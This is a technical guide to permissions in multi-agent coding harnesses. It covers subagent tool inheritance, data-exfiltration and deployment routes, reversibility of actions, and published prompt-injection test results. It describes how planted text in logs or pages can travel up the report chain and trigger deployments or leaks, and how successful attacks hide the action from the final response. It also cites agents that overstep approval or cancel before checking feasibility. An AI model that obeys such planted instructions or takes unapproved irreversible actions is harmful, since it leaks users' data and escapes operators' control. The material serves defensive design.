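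A Codex definition can put a subagent in a read-only sandbox, as OpenAI does for an agent that explores code. But choices the user makes during the session override the definition, which is convenient for the user but a problem for whoever wrote the definition. If the user starts Codex with --yolo, which skips approvals and the sandbox, the exploring agent is no longer read-only. Claude Code's permissive modes likewise override the permission mode set in a subagent's definition.

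Codex also differs in who decides to delegate. In June 2026, OpenAI still said that Codex starts subagents only when the user explicitly asks. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, reports that version 0.142 kept this behaviour as one mode and added a proactive mode, in which Codex may start subagents on its own. The limits on depth and threads apply in both modes.

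OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to messaging services. A subagent starts with the tool policy of its parent, or of the agent it is standing in for. OpenClaw then removes the tools for scheduling jobs, managing the main program and sending messages to other sessions, according to its *Sub-agent tool policy*. An ordinary allow setting can't restore these tools.

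By default, OpenClaw also applies the parent's restrictions to the child, so a restricted agent can't get around its limits by delegating. Claude Code's documentation doesn't clearly say that it offers this protection. An OpenClaw operator can make exceptions. In OpenClaw's example, an intake agent can't run commands or edit files but may hand work to a coding agent that can. The exception frees the coding agent only from the intake agent's own restrictions, and the coding agent can't pass the exception on to a third agent. If the operator withdraws the exception, OpenClaw blocks later actions that depended on it but doesn't undo effects that have already started.

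This protection has at least one gap. A child may be able to publish to GitHub when its parent can't, if the parent was blocked only by its workspace and the child's workspace qualifies. It is also unclear whether the fixed restrictions apply to subagents that run as visible sessions, which the user can open and type into. In the October 2026 version of its tool policy, OpenClaw applies most of the restrictions to them. In the November version of *Sub-agents*, visible sessions are exempt and can use the message and session tools. An operator who relies on these restrictions should test a visible session.

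Credentials are less tightly restricted than tools. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, each agent can have its own credentials, but the shared ones remain available as a fallback, and no setting removes them. Two agents with different tool lists may therefore sign in to a service as the same user.

OpenClaw also allows much larger trees. Its defaults are five layers and up to five active children for each agent, which permit 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906 active agents, including the first. Each agent that starts others can have eight running at once, and the rest wait in a queue. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* explains that a subagent's children count against its own allowance, not its parent's, so a waiting parent can't take the places its children need. The drawback is that no single limit applies to the whole tree. OpenClaw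 recommends withholding the tool that starts subagents from agents that handle untrusted material.

| | Claude Code, November 2026 | Codex, May and June 2026 | OpenClaw, October and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default tools | Those of the main conversation, minus a short list | Same sandbox policy and MCP servers as the parent session | Those of the parent or target agent, minus scheduling, management and messaging tools |
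| Can a child have access its parent lacks? | Yes, through an MCP server in its definition and probably through nesting | Yes, through an MCP server in its definition | Only by an operator's exception or in special cases such as publishing to GitHub |
| Layers below the first agent | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Number of agents | 20 running per session, no total limit | 6 open threads | 5 active children per agent |
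| Who gets the request for approval | The user, in the main session, with the subagent's name | The user, with the thread's name; if nobody can answer, the call fails | For configuration changes, a person in restricted runs and nobody under Full Access |
| Which setting wins | A permissive session mode overrides the subagent's mode | The user's choices in the session override the definition | A denial overrides a permission |

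### Full inheritance or separate grants

The case for full inheritance is that the subagent will have the tools to finish its task. A parent often can't predict which ones the work will need. A subagent sent to find a bug may have to run a test, look up a library's documentation and query a database before it finds the cause. If one of those tools is missing, it returns an incomplete answer after using time and tokens. It may also look for a less suitable way to do the same thing. In the ReDel experiments, agents also wasted effort by passing a task down the tree in search of an agent with better tools.

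Inheritance also needs no setup. With separate grants, someone has to write a definition for each role and update it when the work changes. The descriptions in those definitions take up space in the parent's context, and Claude Code warns when they exceed 15,000 tokens in total.

Granting tools one by one limits how many agents can do harm. A log reader with only Read and Grep may misunderstand its task or read a planted instruction in a log file, but the worst it can do directly is return a wrong report. With inherited tools, it could act on the instruction itself. Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend narrow subagents, though partly because a small tool set keeps them on task. Neither company's manual gives figures for how often tasks fail because a subagent has too few tools, so the size of that risk is a matter of judgement.

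For large trees, writing a grant for each role seems better than full inheritance, because the work of writing grants grows with the number of roles, while the exposure from inheritance grows with the number of agents. In the payment repair, the 400 agents that each read one log file share a single role, so one short definition covers them all. Full inheritance would let all 400 run the deploy command.

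Inheriting the parent's tools is probably fine for a single subagent that works with an attentive user. In a tree of agents, most agents can have tools that only read from the company's own systems, but tools that send, publish, make payments or deploy should be granted by name to the agents whose jobs require them. An allowlist suits this second group better than a denylist because newly connected tools stay unavailable until someone adds them.

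A list that is too strict takes up the user's time and also reduces safety, because a user who has to approve one call after another is more likely to choose the approval that lasts for the rest of the session. In Claude Code, that approval covers every agent.

### The access list for the payment repair

Suppose the engineer runs the repair in Claude Code in default mode, in a session with MCP connections to the company's email and code hosting. Shell commands can use the company's deploy credential. The second column below shows what each agent gets if nobody has written a tools field, and the third shows a tools list written for this repair.

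| Agent | Without a tools field | With a list for the job | Can it deploy with that list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Every tool in the session | Read, Grep, Edit, Write, Bash, Agent | Only by starting another agent |
| Log reader | Shell, file editing, web, email, code hosting, Agent | Read, Grep | No |
| Patch writer | The same | Read, Grep, Edit, Write, Bash | No, if the shell has no deploy credential |
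| Release agent | The same | Read, Agent | Only by starting another agent |
| Rollout agent | The same | Read and the deploy server's tools | Yes |

Without the lists, all 405 agents have a shell that can use the deploy credential, including the 400 that each read one log file. In default mode, a prompt may still stop the deploy command until the engineer gives any one agent lasting approval to run it.

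The tool lists control which subagents can deploy only if the shell can't reach the deploy credential. The patch writer needs the shell to run its tests, so the company moves the credential to an MCP server that performs deployments. Only the rollout agent's definition names that server. The parent keeps the file and shell tools because its subagents get their tools from the main conversation.

The log reader loses the Agent tool, so it has to search the 400 files itself, which will take longer. If it kept the tool, it could start any kind of subagent the session permits, including the rollout agent, so an instruction planted in a log file could cause a deployment by getting the log reader to start that agent.

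The release agent needs the Agent tool, and Claude Code would ignore a list of permitted subagent types in its definition. The engineer therefore adds session-wide deny rules for forks and for general-purpose and claude, the two built-in subagents that receive every available tool. A depth limit of two layers prevents the rollout agent from receiving the Agent tool. When the prompt for the deployment appears, the engineer should approve only that call, not the rest of the session.

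## How a subagent's tool call sends data out or puts code into service

An agent's tools list shows which operations it can request, but not what those operations affect. The same command might upload a patch for review at one company and start a release at another, where the code host (the service that stores the company's code) is connected to the live servers. To find out which agents can send data out or change a running service, an operator has to trace each tool call beyond the harness and note the credential it uses, the boundary it crosses and the record it leaves.

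The boundary depends on which harm the operator wants to prevent. In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, Molly Wang (2026) discusses a case much like the payment repair, in which a coding agent sends subagents to diagnose and patch a production service. Wang counts an agent as sandboxed only if outside controls make the specified harm impossible for it. An agent working on a copy of the repository without network access would usually qualify. But if the company treats any reading of sensitive data as a harm, an agent crosses the boundary as soon as it opens a file containing that data.

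Such a policy is reasonable for some data, because the harness sends everything the agent reads to the model. Even a log-reading agent with no tool for sending data passes customer details to the model's provider when it opens a file containing them, unless the company runs the model itself.

### Routes for data

| Route | Credential | Boundary crossed | Record left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web request | Usually none | From the company's network to whoever runs the address | The call in the harness's transcript, the company's network log if it keeps one, and the recipient's own log |
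| Shell command with network access | Any key, token or saved login that the shell can read | From the machine to any address the network allows | The text of the command, and the destination in the network log |
| MCP connector for email, chat or code hosting | A token for the service, often for the user's own account | From that account to everyone who receives the message or can open the page | The message or post, and the service's audit log |
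| Shared file | The user's access to the folder | From the agent's workspace to every person and program that reads the folder | A version history, if the storage keeps one |

A web request can send data out even when its purpose is to read a page, because the server receives the full address, which can contain data. A web search also sends its query to the search company. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes fixed rules about which addresses the Gemini agent may open or pass information to, partly to stop private data from leaking through links.

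Shell commands are harder to reconstruct. The transcript shows the command, but not the requests made by any script it runs. A network log usually shows the destination and the amount of data, but encryption hides the content.

The risk of sending data through a connector depends more on the recipient than on the tool. A subagent can use the same email tool to write to a colleague or a stranger, and the same code-hosting tool to comment on a private or public project. If the connector signs in as the user, the audit log shows the user's name whichever agent made the call, so the operator needs the harness's transcript to identify the agent.

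A subagent can send data out by saving it to a shared file. The data leaves later, when a program copies its folder to a supplier, a website serves the file, or a contractor opens a build log. This is easy to miss because saving a file seems like internal work. The agent that wrote the file may have finished by the time the data leaves, and its transcript shows only a local write.

### Routes for code

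| Route | Credential | Boundary crossed | Record left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push that triggers an automatic release | A code-hosting key or token with write access | From the repository to the live servers | The commit, the code host's log and the release system's log |
| Merge | An account with the right to merge | From a proposed change to the branch that the company releases | The merge, with the account and any reviews |
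| Published package | A publishing token for the package registry | From the company to everyone who installs the new version | A version entry in the registry |
| Cloud command | A cloud key or a temporary role | From the agent's machine to the company's servers | The cloud provider's audit log, under that key or role |
| Database migration | A database login that can change tables | From the code to the stored data | An entry in the list of completed migrations, and the database's log if someone has turned it on |

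A push uploads commits to the code host. Many companies run a release system that builds, tests and deploys every change on a chosen branch, using its own deploy credential. An agent that can push to that branch can therefore release software without access to that credential. An operator who searches only for agents with access to the credential will miss this one.

A merge can start the same release system. Some code hosts can merge a change automatically once its tests pass. If an agent can edit both the code and the tests, it can meet that condition on its own. The merge record looks normal because the tests did pass.

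The name on a commit is weak evidence of who made it, because Git takes the name from a setting on the machine. The code host's log is better evidence, because it shows which account pushed the commit.

Projects outside the company can install a published package. If a project accepts new versions automatically, its next build installs the new version without anyone deciding to use it.

A database migration is a script that changes the structure or contents of a database to suit new code. Release systems often run pending migrations during deployment, so an agent that only adds a migration file to the repository can change the live database when someone else deploys. The list of completed migrations records that the script ran, but not the values it replaced.

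Cloud audit logs have gaps too. Providers usually log administrative commands by default, but many log access to stored data only if the customer turns that logging on.

### What safe-researcher and no-writes can still do

Two of Anthropic's example subagents can do more than their names suggest. The one named `safe-researcher` is limited to Read, Grep, Glob and Bash, and the one named `no-writes` inherits every tool except Write and Edit.

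In the table, "open" means the subagent has a tool for the route. A permission prompt, a network limit or a missing credential may still stop the call.

| Route | safe-researcher | no-writes | Setting that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFetch and WebSearch | Closed | Open | Both names under `disallowedTools` |
| Shell command with network access | Open | Open | For safe-researcher, no Bash in `tools`; for no-writes, Bash, PowerShell and Monitor under `disallowedTools` |
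| MCP connectors | Closed | Open | `mcp__*` under `disallowedTools` |
| Shared file | Open through the shell | Open through the shell, NotebookEdit and some connectors | The shell and connector settings above, plus NotebookEdit under `disallowedTools` |
| Push | Open through the shell | Open through the shell and a code-hosting connector | `Bash(git push *)` in `permissions.deny`; for a GitHub connector, `mcp__github` under `disallowedTools` |
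| Merge, package, cloud command or migration | Open through the shell | Open through the shell and any connector that offers it | The shell and connector settings above, or credentials that neither can use |
| Report to the parent | Open | Open | None |

Every open route in the safe-researcher column except the report comes from Bash. Anthropic's tutorial contains a more restrictive definition, for a subagent called code-improver that the user asks Claude to make read-only. Its tools are Read, Grep and Glob, so it has no direct route, but it also can't run a test or any other command to check its suggestions.

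If a research subagent needs the shell, the operator can add deny rules for particular commands. These rules apply to the whole session, so a rule against `git push` also blocks an agent whose job is to push. That rule doesn't block cloud commands or package publishing. Keeping the credentials for those where the shell can't access them is safer than trying to list every command that could use them.

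The no-writes definition needs many more corrections. NotebookEdit can still change notebook files, and Monitor runs commands as Bash does. Unless the subagent is at the depth limit, it also keeps the Agent tool and can ask another subagent to do the writing. Adding all of these to `disallowedTools` makes the definition longer than code-improver's.

Another setting, `isolation: worktree`, gives a subagent its own copy of the repository. Claude Code then blocks shell commands that would redirect Git into the user's main copy. The setting prevents subagents from overwriting each other's work, but it doesn't limit network access. The copy keeps the code host's address, so a push from it can still start a release.

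### A report that the parent acts on

A subagent with only reading tools can still cause a deployment if its parent believes what it reports. This indirect route has four steps:

1. The subagent reads something that people outside the company can write to, such as a web page, an email or a log that contains customers' messages.
2. It writes a report that repeats a false claim or a recommendation from that material.
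3. The harness places the report in the parent's context window as the result of a tool call.
4. The parent calls a tool on the strength of the report, or passes the job to an agent that has the tool.

The call in step 4 uses the acting agent's credential and has to satisfy only that agent's permission rules. Nothing in the subagent's definition can block this route, because the parent started the subagent to get its report. The route can also operate without an attacker, as when a subagent misreads an error message and its report leads the parent to "repair" a working service.

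An operator can map these routes by drawing an arrow from one agent to another whenever text from the first enters the second's context window. Reports go up the tree and task messages go down. Shared files go sideways, as do the messages that Claude Code's background subagents can send with the SendMessage tool. Outside text can influence an action if a path of arrows leads from an agent that reads the text to an agent that can take the action.

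Such paths are very common in a tree where each subagent reports to its parent, because a report can travel up to the first agent, which can then write a task message to any agent it starts afterwards. Taking tools away from the reading agent limits what it can do directly but doesn't remove the path. The path can break if the acting agent finishes before the reading agent reports, or if a parent passes on only a number or a choice from a fixed list.

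### Why nesting makes a call harder to trace

Each agent in a chain condenses what it received and can easily drop the source of a claim. Suppose a customer complains that yesterday's update broke card payments, and the complaint is logged. A subagent reports, "A customer blames yesterday's update." Its parent passes this on as "Yesterday's update caused the failure," and the next agent receives the instruction "Reverse yesterday's update." That agent can't tell that its instruction is based on a guess by someone outside the company.

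An investigator who starts from the reversal finds a valid command, a clear instruction and no outside text in the acting agent's context window. The complaint is in the context window of another agent, which may have finished much earlier. In the larger version of the payment repair, 400 agents each read a log file. The path from one of them to the rollout agent runs through five context windows, going up through two reports and down through two task messages.

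To trace a command back through the agents that led to it, an investigator needs to know each agent's parent, the task message it received, the material it read and the report it returned. A record of tool calls and times shows which agent ran the command but not why. The services' logs add little if all the agents signed in with the same account.

Condensing can also help, because a planted instruction may be left out after two rounds of summary. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the models and on how the parent agents ask for reports. The main public tests of prompt injection don't show which is stronger, because they give a single agent access to both the planted text and the harmful tool.

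### How often planted instructions succeed

In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published an early set of such tests. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* uses "agent hijacking" to mean prompt injection that makes an agent carry out a different, harmful task. The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates are out of date, but the harms match the routes above.

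CAISI worked with AgentDojo, a test framework that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack chat and a bank. It added three kinds of harm that the framework had lacked:

- downloading and running an untrusted program, in an isolated environment that represented the user's computer
- sending out user data in bulk, such as all of the user's cloud files
- emailing a personalised link to everyone the user was due to meet

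The strongest attack already in the framework succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used during development. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments. The low success rate of the old attacks was therefore weak evidence that the model would resist new ones.

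CAISI also looked at five harmful tasks separately. The average success rate was 57% for one attempt and 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times, but rates differed widely between tasks. Attacks meant to make the agent run a malicious script often succeeded, while those meant to make it send out the user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom seldom did. The rate for each route is therefore more useful than the average for assessing a system.

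*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger test, a public contest in late 2025 in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call business tools, write code or operate a screen. To succeed, an attack had to cause the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also keep it out of the agent's final response. A program checked for the action in most scenarios, and a separate judge scored the response.

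Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which tool call they had to cause. A real attacker would usually know less, but could adapt over several turns. Ten of the 13 models ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may not match how companies use them.

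The rule about hiding the action matters for nested agents because a parent receives a subagent's report and not its tool calls, just as the user in the contest saw only the final response. Dziemian and colleagues found 8,648 successful attacks, most of which would have left a parent with a normal-looking report. They add that tool histories are often too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

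Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest, has since repeated it several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the scenarios as aimed at irreversible harms, including sending out private data, destroying data, compromising systems and making unintended payments.

Newer models vary even more widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results for new releases on tests that the company keeps private so that developers can't train on them. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relays a TechCrunch report on the tracker's December 2026 launch, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

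These figures aren't comparable with the contest's 0.5% to 8.5%, which count single attempts. Allowing more attempts can raise the success rate substantially. According to Anthropic's July figures for Claude Opus 5, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers had a 0.2% chance of success with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15.

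According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that arrived directly through chat, but failed more often when attacks came through tools and outside content. The failure rate a developer reports for chat is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for an agent that reads email.

Operators often give the reading to cheaper models, so the model that encounters planted text can be the one least able to resist it. In the July figures, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.9% of the time against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, about three times the rate for Opus 5. The smaller versions of GPT-5.6 also did worse than Sol. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between capability and resistance across developers, so looking up the particular model is better than judging it by its price.

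CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which analyzes the same contest, adds that attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the reverse. In Claude Code, a subagent running on the small, cheap model Haiku starts its own subagents on Haiku by default, even when the main conversation uses Opus.

### The routes in the payment repair

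Suppose the payment company's release system deploys every change on the main branch, and the session's shell can use the engineer's code-hosting login. With the tool lists written for the repair, the map looks like this:

| Agent | Text from others that it reads | Direct routes out | Who acts on its report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log reader | Logs, including text that customers typed | None | Parent |
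| Patch writer | The parent's message, the code and test results | Shell commands with network access; a push that starts a release | Parent |
| Release agent | The parent's message and the rollout agent's report | None of its own, but it can start the rollout agent | Parent |
| Rollout agent | The release agent's message | The deploy server's tools | Release agent |
| Parent | The engineer's request and its subagents' reports | The same shell routes as the patch writer | Engineer |

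Moving the deploy credential to a separate server was meant to let only the rollout agent deploy directly. But the patch writer and the parent can also deploy by pushing code. The company can prevent this by giving the session a code-hosting token that can write only to review branches, and by keeping the engineer's own login off the machine where the agents run.

Customer data can also leave without any planted instruction. Suppose the log reader's report quotes a failed payment, including the customer's name and part of the card number. The parent sends the quotation to the patch writer as an example of the fault. The patch writer turns it into a test and pushes it with the patch, so everyone with access to the repository can read the customer's details. The token for review branches doesn't prevent this, because the review branch is on the same code host. The engineer can tell the log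 reader to report error codes and line numbers instead of quoting whole entries, but it is more dependable to have the payment service leave names and card numbers out of its logs.

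## How to tell whether an action can be undone

Once an operator has traced where the agents' tool calls lead, the next step is to work out which effects the company could reverse. If the patch writer breaks a file in its own copy of the code, the company can throw the copy away. But if it pushes a test that contains a customer's details, other people may read them before someone deletes the test.

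An action is irreversible if the operator cannot undo its external effect, or cannot do so in time or at an acceptable cost. This depends partly on the operator's preparations. For example, a company can recover the data from a dropped (deleted) database table only if it has a good backup.

Whether an action can be undone is separate from whether the user authorised it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) is about agents that complete a harmless task but also do things the user never approved. Some of those things may be easy to undo, and a user may knowingly order a payment that can't be reversed.

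### Five questions about an action

1. Does a complete copy of the earlier state exist? A log entry that records a change to a table doesn't help unless it also contains the old values.
2. Who can put the earlier state back? The agent may need an administrator's help, and the operator may need a supplier's.
3. How long would it take? A four-hour restore may be acceptable for a monthly sales report, but not for a table that the payment service reads at every purchase.
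4. What would it cost? The cost includes any work that people have done since the action and that the restore would erase.
5. Has anyone outside the operator's control received, copied or relied on the result?

If the answer to question 5 is yes, the operator can't fully undo the action, however good the backup is.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for calling an action restorable: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Time and cost also matter, because a restore is of little use if customers leave before it finishes.

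An operator should try the undo procedure before relying on it. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent made a Git commit and a colleague then made another. The usual undo command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. In another test, the agent edited a text file, someone else edited it later, and the operator's software restored the saved copy, which erased the later edit in all eight cases. A merge that removed only the agent's edit worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits were on the same line, the software stopped and left the decision to a person.

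These are small tests on made-up files, so they show that undoing an action can go wrong, but not how often. They also suggest that undoing it becomes harder as time passes, because other people keep working on the same files and tables.

### Why a backup doesn't help with disclosure

When an agent deletes a table, the company can undo the deletion if it has a backup to copy the rows from. Someone should have restored that backup recently and checked the result, since a backup can turn out to be incomplete or unreadable. The agent's own credential shouldn't be able to delete the backup.

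When an agent discloses a table, restoring a backup doesn't help, because the company still has its data. The problem is that someone else now has a copy. The company can ask the recipient to delete it but can't check that they did, or make them forget what they read. If the table contains passwords, the company can change them so that the leaked ones stop working, but it has no similar fix for a customer's medical history.

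Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) say the sender can make up for it with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible. Whether a correction is enough probably depends mostly on the content. It is enough for a wrong meeting time if it arrives before anyone has travelled, but not for an attached list of patients. An operator who gives an agent an email tool doesn't yet know what the agent will write, so it is safer to classify sending email as irreversible.

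Waghmare and Sufi are less strict about messages that a system sends as a side effect. If closing a support ticket also notifies the customer, they judge the action by whether someone can reopen the ticket. They acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance. An operator who cares about what customers hear should also consider whether the notification can be undone.

### Refunds, corrections and sagas

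A refund returns the money but doesn't undo the payment's other effects. The customer may have gone without the money for a week, and the company may not get its card fees back. A compensating action like a refund leads to a state that people accept, but that state may differ from the original one.

Database researchers drew this distinction long before LLM agents existed. A database groups changes into transactions, each of which takes effect completely or not at all. Until a transaction commits, which makes its changes final, the database can cancel it, and no other user has relied on those changes. Keeping a transaction open is impractical for a job that lasts hours, because other users would have to wait for the records it uses.

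In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long job into short transactions. Each one commits immediately and has a compensating transaction meant to undo it. If a travel agent books a flight and then a hotel but can't find a car, the saga cancels the hotel, then the flight. The airline may keep a fee, and it may have turned away another passenger while the seat was taken, so the cancellation doesn't restore the earlier state.

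Agents that use databases face the same problem. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that commits each change before it returns a result to the agent. When they sent the database's cancel command afterward, no open transaction was left to cancel. They could still write the old value back if they had saved it beforehand and nobody had changed that row since.

Some agent systems now borrow from sagas. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes one, SagaLLM, which plans a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order if the job fails. Compensating actions are tool calls and can also fail, so the plan should name a person to take over if one does.

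Zhai and colleagues recommend leaving irreversible steps until late in a job and giving tools a way to cancel what they did. They argue that once an agent has acted, a better model can't reduce the work needed to make up for the action's effects.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) found that agents sometimes act before checking whether the next step is possible. When asked to cancel a flight and book a seat on the next one, agents cancelled first, then found no suitable seat and told the user that the rebooking had failed.

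Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other task is the same except for one change, such as a missing detail or a conflicting record, that should make the agent refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts scores 0%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Newer models may do better. About half the tasks are only requests for information, so the score measures more than caution about irreversible steps.

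### Classes of reversibility

Three of these papers sort actions by what someone can do afterwards, and their classes mostly line up.

| After the action | Zhai and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | Idempotent | Not scored | No effect |
| Someone can restore the earlier state exactly | Reversible | Has an inverse, sometimes only under a condition | Restorable |
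| Someone can reach an acceptable state at a known cost | Compensable | Compensable with a loss | Compensable |
| Recovery needs another person or open-ended effort | Irreversible if the cost is prohibitive | No separate class | Hard to recover |
| Nothing helps | Irreversible | Uses something up, or has an outside effect | Irreversible |

A compensable action is irreversible under the definition above because part of its effect remains. Classing these actions separately is still useful because an operator can decide in advance how much compensation is acceptable, such as refunds of up to $50 a day.

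Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. They labelled 333 tools (62%) as having no effect, 115 (21%) as irreversible, 39 as hard to recover from, 31 as restorable and 18 as compensable. They counted each tool once, regardless of how often agents call it.

The labels are drafts. In a later review, Sufi rated 148 of the tools again, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the others were stricter. The review covered all 31 tools labelled restorable, and only one kept that label. This suggests that people tend to call an action restorable before they have considered who might see it or who has to do the restoring, although the review isn't independent evidence.

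Kang and colleagues turn the classes into a score from 0 to 1. For a compensating action, the score is

confidence × (1 − loss)

where a human author sets both numbers in advance. A refund with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2 scores 0.72. An irreversible action scores 0, and a sequence of actions gets the score of its weakest step. The system refuses anything below 0.80, so it would refuse this payment.

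Tests of the system used simulated customer service, with six models and three kinds of business. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points, but five did worse on retail tasks. The benchmark rewards completed tasks, so the results don't show how much harm the refusals prevented.

Zhai and colleagues also propose rating a whole system by the share of an agent's tools that are read-only or reversible. This ratio is easy to calculate but can mislead, because it ignores how often each tool is called. An agent with nine reading tools and one payment tool scores 0.9 and can still make a hundred payments.

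Safety benchmarks more often sort tasks by the type of harm. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark. Each is an ordinary programming request that leads to harm if the agent carries it out naively. They include 126 on code tampering, 104 on information leaks and 82 on data destruction. The type of harm doesn't determine whether anyone can undo it. A company can usually restore tampered code from an earlier version if it hasn't released the code, but it can't take back a leak.

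### Drawing the line by tool

The simplest rule gives each tool a fixed label. In MCP, these labels are called annotations, and the server that offers the tool fills them in. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the four that describe a tool's behaviour.

| Annotation | What it claims when true | Value if the server leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | false |
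| destructiveHint | The tool may destroy something, not just add to it | true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | false |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | true |

These defaults are cautious, because a tool without annotations counts as destructive and open to the outside. But many servers leave the annotations out, and applications differ in how strictly they follow the defaults. The description dates from March 2026, and the Model Context Protocol specification has changed since, so a developer should check the current version.

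The annotations are hints, and a server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The specification requires applications to distrust annotations unless they trust the server. An application can safely add safeguards because of a hint, but it can reasonably skip a confirmation because of one only if the operator runs the server or has examined it.

Even accurate hints don't show whether an action can be undone. Sending an email adds a message and destroys nothing, so a server can truthfully set destructiveHint to false, even though the email usually can't be unsent. idempotentHint is also easy to misread. Deleting the same file twice has no more effect than deleting it once, which makes the call safe to repeat but no easier to undo.

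Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints of 481 tools into their own classes, and the results differed from their draft labels for 118 tools. Ten tools that they had labelled irreversible had read-only hints. The hints also cannot express compensation.

Web requests are the main kind of read-only action that can do harm, because the address can carry private data. Zhai and colleagues still list fetching a web page among the actions that change nothing. Of the recorded runs in which a planted instruction had succeeded, Waghmare and Sufi could identify the harmful call in 29. A rule requiring approval before every write would have caught 18 of these calls. Extending the rule to web requests made after the agent has read data would have caught all 29, with only 9 more prompts on top of the 1,895 in harmless runs. The runs all used one older model, and nobody tested the rule on a live agent.

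### Drawing the line by action and arguments

A harness can also check a call's arguments, so that it treats deleting one temporary file differently from deleting the user's home folder. As of September 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* contains two lists for Claude Code based on such distinctions.

One list covers actions that no permission mode approves automatically. It includes calls that match the operator's own rule to ask, tools that need a person's input, and commands that delete critical folders such as the home folder or the root of the disk. In auto mode, the classifier may approve such a deletion, although the heading suggests that a person always decides. Apart from deletions, the list depends mostly on what the operator or a tool's developer has marked. Making payments, sending emails and publishing packages aren't on it by default.

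The other list covers what the classifier in auto mode blocks by default, and it is much longer. Grouped by effect, it includes:

| Effect | Examples |
|---|---|
| Lost data | Mass deletion in cloud storage, irreversible deletion of files older than the session, a force push, commands that tear down cloud infrastructure |
| Changes to live systems | Production deployments and migrations, changes to DNS records, switching a production feature on or off |
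| Disclosure | Sending sensitive data to outside addresses, opening a tunnel that exposes a local service to the internet |
| Access | Granting permissions on a cloud account or repository, merging a change that no person has approved |

Some of these actions are easy to reverse, so this is better read as a list of risky actions than of irreversible ones. For example, an engineer can switch a production feature back on in seconds, but customers notice at once when it is off.

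The classifier blocks a command that rewrites the latest commit if that commit comes from outside the current session, and usually also if it has already been pushed to the code host. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes runs, Claude Code checks for them and passes the result to the classifier.

A list like this can't cover effects that depend on how a company has set up its systems. Auto mode allows a push to the repository's default branch but blocks production deployments. At the payment company, a push to the main branch deploys code to production. Auto mode gives extra scrutiny to other branches whose names suggest a release, such as "production", but the name "main" doesn't suggest one. The operator can add a rule that requires confirmation before every push, or one that blocks pushes to main.

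Other developers require approval for different actions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) gives instructions that tell a coding agent to ask before it pushes code, comments on an issue or sends a message, because other people can see the result. This rule is closer to question 5 than Anthropic's rule on pushes is. But it relies on instructions to the model, which may misjudge a case or lose track of them in a long session.

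### Drawing the line by outcome

In Molly Wang's September 2026 paper, the operator first names an outcome to prevent, such as faulty code handling customers' payments. An agent crosses the boundary, a step Wang calls activation, when it takes an action or receives a capability that could cause that outcome. In a bank, for example, an agent can draft a transfer without activation, but it needs approval to execute the transfer.

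Granting a capability has to count as an activation because the harness may not get another chance to intervene. If the rollout agent has a deploy credential that works for an hour, it can deploy many times during that hour without asking anyone. Wang therefore requires the approval of such a grant to cover every use and its later effects. Otherwise, each use and each retry needs its own decision. If the harness cancels a request before the agent receives anything, no activation has taken place.

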